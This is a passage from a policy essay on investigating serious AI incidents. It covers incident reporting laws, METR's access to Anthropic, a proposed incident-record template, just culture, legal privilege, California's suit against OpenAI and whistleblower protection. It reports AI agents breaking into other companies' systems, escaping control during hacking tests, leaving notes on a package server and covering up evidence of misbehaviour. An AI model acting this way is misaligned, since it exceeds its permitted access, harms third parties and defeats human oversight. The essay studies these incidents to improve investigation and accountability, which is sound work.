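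These are good reasons to limit what companies report and who can read it, but they don't justify the present thresholds. In California, for example, a break-in at another company by hundreds of agents need not be reported. The number of reports depends mostly on how the law defines a reportable incident. Lawmakers could require a prompt report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, and a short summary every few months of near-misses inside the company. Authorities could also accept a single form and share it with each other.

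Deciding how much detail to require is harder. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national reporting hub whose forms would allow as much information as possible but require very little, so that companies would spend less time on reports and be less afraid of leaks. This suits near-misses, where regulators mainly need to see patterns. After a serious incident, a company that has to provide very little information will probably leave out its managers' decisions first.

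Wider reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Matias and Zhang think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. A company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report, so regulators should ask how companies searched as well as what they found. Candid reports also create a liability problem, because plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a statement of what engineers knew and when. The next section covers this problem.

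### What outside investigators may see and publish

Outsiders have received much more information through private agreements than through the reporting laws. METR has worked at Anthropic under several arrangements with considerably different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had the least access. They wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

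In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR's largest published project at the company examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR devoted the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time posts to the project between 12 August and 29 October, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

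The public can check only part of the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster.

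METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss, but they know which evidence that is. METR could also disagree with the company in public. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), written under the same terms, agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

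Neither of these projects investigated an incident. METR's eight-week inquiry into Anthropic's four break-ins is separate, and there is no sign that its findings were public by early December 2026. METR's list of updates from 23 November includes no report on it, but that is weak evidence because the list also omits METR's August report on OpenAI.

Anthropic came across the transcripts that revealed the fourth break-in before the inquiry was finished, while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing records for an outsider can therefore expose gaps in a company's own investigation.

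Anthropic's reason for the November redactions would apply less to much of the information an MTO team needs. Data on how fast a company improves its models can help a competitor. A competitor would probably gain little from knowing which manager approved a restart, or that nobody had checked a partner's internet connection. These facts can embarrass a company and expose it to lawsuits, but they are rarely trade secrets. An agreement for an incident inquiry could therefore limit redactions to technical secrets, security flaws and personal data, and require the company to give a reason for each redaction.

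### What a shared record should contain

Members of Congress have already asked for some of the information an MTO analysis needs. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained to Anthropic that the company had not released the logs of its incidents. A follow-up letter repeated questions that Anthropic's reply had not addressed: whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular had noticed anything unusual before 23 July, whether they had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

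A standard record would make such questions routine. The author's own proposal, below, divides each field into what anyone could read, what only a regulator could read, and what companies could share with one another.

| Field | Public | Confidential to the regulator | Shared among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Main events, with the dates when they happened, when the company noticed and when it told those affected | Full event-and-cause chart, with times and sources | How the agent got past each control, once the flaws are repaired |
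| Versions and permissions | Type of model and the access it had | Exact version, settings, system prompt and credentials | Tools and permissions that made the harm possible |
| Logs | Which records exist, for what period, and any gaps | The logs, or supervised access to them | Short extracts that show the behaviour |
| Decisions | What the company decided, when, at what level and why | Names, minutes, messages and interview notes | The rule or practice behind the decision, and its replacement |
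| Earlier warnings | Dates and a short description of each | Original alerts, who received them and what they did | Signs that other companies could search for |
| Barriers | Which failed, which were missing and which held | Test results and configurations | How the barriers that held stopped or revealed the agent |
| Causes | Each cause, marked as established, probable or unknown | Evidence for each, including re-runs | Technical findings that may apply to other models |

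The timeline needs at least three dates: when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it. Legal deadlines run from discovery, so a company can notify everyone within a day of discovering an incident that began months earlier.

The incident record should include whether an agent could have altered the logs. In October METR argued that tools for observing agents deserve the same protection as critical security equipment, because agents have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Companies should also have to save logs before an incident is confirmed, because by then they may already have deleted those from the first near-miss.

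Companies will be least willing to complete the field on decisions, which is also the field that needs the most care in a public record. The public version could refer to "the manager responsible for the test" without giving a name. In a small team this may still identify the person, so the regulator should be able to approve a vaguer description. But the public version should keep the reason for the decision, because other companies can't learn from a restart unless they know whether a deadline, a misunderstanding or a lack of authority to object caused it.

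OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July shows how far the public accounts would fill this part of the record:

- **Decision:** resume hacking tests after rebuilding the package server
- **Who approved it:** unknown
- **What they knew:** the server had been compromised and repaired; the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board
- **Earlier warnings:** about 26 May, 27 June and 5 July
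- **Alternatives they considered:** unknown
- **Reason for restarting then:** unknown

OpenAI published a technical report that gives times to the minute, but half of these entries on the form are blank. A regulator could send the form back.

Incident reports should have a separate field for barriers that worked, because news coverage and legal definitions seldom mention them. Hugging Face's monitoring flagged the intruder, and an alert on its own network led OpenAI to stop the tests. Other companies might copy these measures.

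Companies will share the data in the last column only if they trust whoever holds it. Croxton and colleagues suggested that NIST host their hub because it sets standards but does not enforce rules. NASA has a similar role in American aviation, where it runs the confidential reporting system on behalf of the regulator. They estimated that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Anyone filing a report could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Companies that contributed, or at least let the hub share an anonymous version of their incident, would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports.

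This incentive would probably work best for the large developers, who have the most to report and the most to learn from one another. Anonymity would be difficult, however, because only a few companies train the most capable models and their engineers could often guess which company a report described. A neutral body could combine several similar incidents before circulating them, but the combined report would lose some of the sequence and context that an MTO analysis depends on.

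## Blame, legal liability and the protection of staff who report

In the pump example, the evening technician signed alone for a check that needed two people. He could tell the team that everyone on his shift had done the same since the spring. If he expects to lose his job for admitting it, he will probably mention only his colleague's remark about the seal. Old work orders would show the single signatures, but somebody would have to think to check them. Otherwise, the team could easily conclude that two men had misunderstood each other on one Monday.

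An MTO investigation depends more on candid witnesses than a purely technical investigation does, because habits, pressures and reasons for decisions often leave no record. Staff who describe them may be dismissed, and their employer may be sued.

### Just culture

A just culture is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly or mean harm. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s, and a 2014 EU regulation on aviation reporting made it law. Under that regulation, front-line staff should not be punished for actions or decisions consistent with their experience and training. The protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

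Many organisations also use a middle category, which the American safety consultant David Marx calls at-risk behaviour. The examples below are invented.

| Conduct | At the plant | In an AI test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A technician takes "the seal is done" to mean that the pump is ready | An engineer takes an alert for normal activity in a hacking test | Support the person and fix the conditions |
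| At-risk behaviour | He signs alone because everyone on the shift does | A team routinely restarts tests before anyone has read the logs | Coach the people and remove the reason for the habit |
| Recklessness | He knows the valve is closed and signs so that he can go home | A manager knows that agents can still reach the internet and restarts the test anyway | Discipline |

One common way to tell these apart, the substitution test, is to consider whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will achieve little. But the people applying the test usually know how the event ended, which affects their judgement. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the same medical decision as worse when the patient had died.

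It also matters who applies the test. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, argues that staff care less about where the line is drawn between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour than about who draws it. A manager whose staffing cut contributed to an accident has a reason to call the technician reckless.

### Whether protection increases reporting

Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their mistakes confidentially and without punishment. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900.

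An increase that large is hard to explain unless the new law had some effect. But the law both protected people who reported and made it an offence not to report, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. There was also no comparison group for Denmark. The sixtyfold rise in reports doesn't mean that flying had become more dangerous, or that controllers learned proportionately more.

Dekker describes the opposite change in the Netherlands. In 1998, an airliner at Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because another aircraft was crossing the runway. After prosecutors charged three controllers over the incident, reports from Dutch controllers fell by about half. This too is a simple before-and-after comparison.

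Counts of reported errors can be misleading. Amy Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight units of American hospitals and found that the rate of detected errors varied about tenfold. Units with better leadership and teamwork tended to have higher rates. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and found that staff in some were much more willing to discuss mistakes. Edmondson concluded that staff in the well-led units probably were not making more errors but were less afraid to reveal them. Eight units are a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden.

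An AI company that introduces a just culture should therefore expect its incident count to rise at first. A better test of the culture would be the share of planted faults that staff report, as suggested earlier for OpenAI's escalation rules, or, among incidents found in transcripts, the share that someone had already reported.

### Independent bodies that do not assign blame

Norway and Sweden each have an accident investigation authority that is separate from the regulators and the courts. Neither authority decides guilt or liability. The Swedish authority can investigate serious accidents outside transport as well as transport accidents. Norwegian investigators use the NSIA method for four modes of transport and the defence sector. The method has seven stages, ending with safety recommendations, and none involves assessing fault. Norwegian maritime law stops prosecutors from using what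 a person told the Norwegian authority as evidence against that person.

The American counterpart is the National Transportation Safety Board. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigation reports and issued 131 new safety recommendations. It can demand documents and testimony but can't force anyone to carry out a recommendation, so it relies partly on publicity. Its annual report lists recommendations that federal agencies did not act on acceptably.

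Federal law bars the use of the Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so juries in those suits never hear the Board's opinion on the probable cause. But courts can admit factual reports by individual investigators, and the Board usually publishes interview transcripts, so a pilot's admission of a mistake may still be used in a lawsuit. Read literally, the rule also would not apply if a state sued for penalties or a court order rather than damages.

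The Board, too, has some involvement in enforcement, since it hears appeals from pilots and mariners against action taken by other agencies, but it does not start those cases. Its investigators have no fine to justify and no earlier approval to defend, which makes it easier for them to criticise the regulator. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the Board found that the design of the surrounding airspace, for which the government was responsible, posed an intolerable risk.

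### A regulator that investigates and sanctions

Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, investigates serious offshore incidents and also enforces the rules. It can order a company to make changes, stop the company's work, impose fines that grow until the company complies, and help the police. A company can't ignore a regulator with these powers. Havtil's inspectors already know the platforms, and it can issue an order within weeks of an accident.

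The disadvantage is that a witness has to treat the investigator as a possible opponent. Milch and Laumann thought this might be one reason the regulator's reports rarely named causes that arose between companies. A regulator may also be slow to ask whether its own rules or supervision contributed.

Punishment does not guarantee that a company learns. Statoil accepted a fine of 80 million kroner for the Snorre A blowout, yet it had a near-blowout at Gullfaks C six years later. We can't tell from one case whether the fine helped.

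### A company that investigates through its lawyers

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI investigated itself with the help of outside lawyers and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike. An internal group of safety leaders and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the investigation and the remedies.

American companies often hire experts through their lawyers because this can keep the experts' work out of court. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that lawyers and their experts prepare for expected litigation. OpenAI's wording is consistent with this arrangement but does not establish that the company claimed privilege over CrowdStrike's findings.

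Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). A lawyer reading OpenAI's server logs would not make them privileged. Privilege would protect the lawyers' interviews and the experts' analysis, the material an MTO team would most want to see.

Employees get little protection from this arrangement. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and share an employee's interview with prosecutors. Lawyers are supposed to warn employees of this before the interview starts. An on-call engineer who hears the warning may well decide to say as little as possible.

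Privilege also affects what investigators write down. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The court thought the firm would have written much the same report without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared it with dozens of employees. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cyber incidents for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told experts not to recommend improvements or not to write a final report, and limited who inside the company could read the findings, to preserve confidentiality. As a result, the engineers who have to prevent the next breach learn very little from the investigation.

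OpenAI published a long technical report and a plan of action, but it wrote much more about servers than about decisions. Its legal position may help to explain this, though nothing in its accounts confirms it.

| | Independent body | Regulator that can sanction | Company through its lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to evidence** | Legal power to demand it | Legal power to demand it | Fullest access, but only within the company |
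| **Use in court** | Restricted, to a degree that varies by country | Findings can lead directly to sanctions | Analysis may be privileged, but facts are not |
| **Reasons for staff to be candid** | Investigators do not punish anyone | A candid answer may harm the employer or the witness | The employer may disclose or act on what they reveal |
| **Reasons for the public to trust the result** | No stake in the outcome | Public authority, but may overlook its own part | Weak, unless outsiders can check the evidence |
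| **Power to make changes** | Recommends only | Can order them | Can make them at once |

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He had started investigating the company after the break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. The state wants civil penalties and court orders.

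In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that the attack had an organisational cause, an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations.

The complaint also illustrates how legal conflict affects evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. But he also reports that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is far more than the number of incidents it had described publicly, although the passage does not define a loss of control. Legal pressure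 seems to have led OpenAI to disclose the number of incidents but not to explain them.

The two sides even differ on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report traces the company's response to the alert on its own network, the day before the two companies compared credentials. An investigator would try to reconcile these accounts, while each side in a lawsuit has reason to stress the one that helps its case.

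A company watching this case could conclude that candour increases its legal risk. OpenAI had written in its August technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and a plaintiff can quote even a statement that cautious. But silence is also risky, because Bonta has made OpenAI's alleged lack of cooperation part of his case.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

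Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the break-in. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

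OpenAI says the three broke its trust. It wrote on X on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the break-in, or disclose what the three had done.

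The researchers dispute this. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, published on 8 October, the researchers wrote that the dismissals and how the company had communicated them were discouraging open disagreement about safety. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside auditors. They also denied leaking concerns about a new model, Astra, to *The Information*. Whether people could still monitor Astra's reasoning was already a public issue, and Blumenthal had asked OpenAI about it in September.

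Their individual accounts differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

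Outsiders can't decide between these accounts on the published evidence. A company that trains powerful models has good reason to control its secrets, and employers often avoid publishing evidence about individuals. The researchers also have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. But an accusation without details is hard to answer or check.

The effect on future inquiries depends largely on what the remaining staff believe. If they think Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will be guarded with the next outside investigator, even if OpenAI had a different and sufficient reason. OpenAI could reduce this doubt by letting an independent person examine the evidence and publish a short finding on whether contact with METR played any part.

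### What the law protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies called for anonymous reporting channels and an end to retaliation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

California has since made some of this compulsory. SB 53, its law on frontier models, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the people who use it informed.

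This protection has three gaps that matter for an MTO inquiry:

- **Who:** an engineer or recruiter with no role in managing such risks may fall outside the law.
- **What:** "catastrophic" has the same high threshold as in the reporting rules. An employee who saw agents leaving notes on a package server in May 2026 might not have met it.
- **To whom:** the law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not mention outside evaluators such as METR, or journalists.

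California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Much of what an MTO team wants to hear about, such as a rushed restart or an unclear division of roles, is legal, so the law may not protect employees who report it.

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to cover breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover contractors and forbid companies from using contracts to waive the protection.

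All these laws concern people who report wrongdoing, and they do much less for someone who wants to report their own mistake. American aviation has a better model. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA's scheme within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

### Whether no-blame inquiries let companies escape

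A serious objection to these protections is that AI companies are rich and powerful, and an inquiry that blames nobody may suit them. If a report attributes a break-in to "the system", the executives who designed that system can express regret and carry on, while the people harmed get neither compensation nor an admission of fault.

Just culture protects individuals who make honest mistakes, but it does not exempt a company from damages or protect a manager who knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. An MTO report should also make responsibility clearer, because it traces the outcome to particular decisions about staffing, access and testing.

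Liability and safety also need separate inquiries. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* struck a bridge in Baltimore and killed six construction workers. The Justice Department sued the ship's owner and manager, who agreed that October to pay almost $102 million. The safety board continued its own investigation until November 2025 and then made recommendations on protecting other bridges from ships. Its inquiry could address bridge owners who were not part of the lawsuit.

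A safety inquiry can never be completely separated from a legal one. Investigators in both want to interview the same people, whose lawyers may advise them to say nothing to either. Plaintiffs can also use a published safety report to work out where to find evidence. A workable rule would protect what witnesses tell the safety investigators, but leave logs, emails and minutes available to everyone with a legal right to them. This would prevent a company from hiding a document by giving it to the safety inquiry first.

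### An independent board for AI

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. More recently, GovAI and METR have called for independent investigations of serious AI incidents, though not necessarily by a new agency.

The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 with members from agencies and private companies. In 2024 it examined how hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. This shows that an outside body can identify organisational causes at a large technology company. But the board had no power to compel evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed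 its members while they were investigating another major intrusion.

An AI board would therefore need a statute that gives it powers and independence, as the NTSB has. With the power to demand testimony, the board could ask who approved OpenAI's restart of 7 July and what they knew. METR's agreed terms did not allow these questions.

An AI board would also have to work faster than the NTSB usually does. The NTSB took about 17 months to finish its investigation of the door plug that came off an Alaska Airlines aircraft in January 2024, and a company may replace an AI model several times in that time. However, the NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before an investigation ends. After the Washington collision it did so within about two months, and it completed the full investigation a year after the accident. An AI board could likewise issue recommendations on open network connections or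 missing monitors in the first weeks, while it was still interviewing managers.
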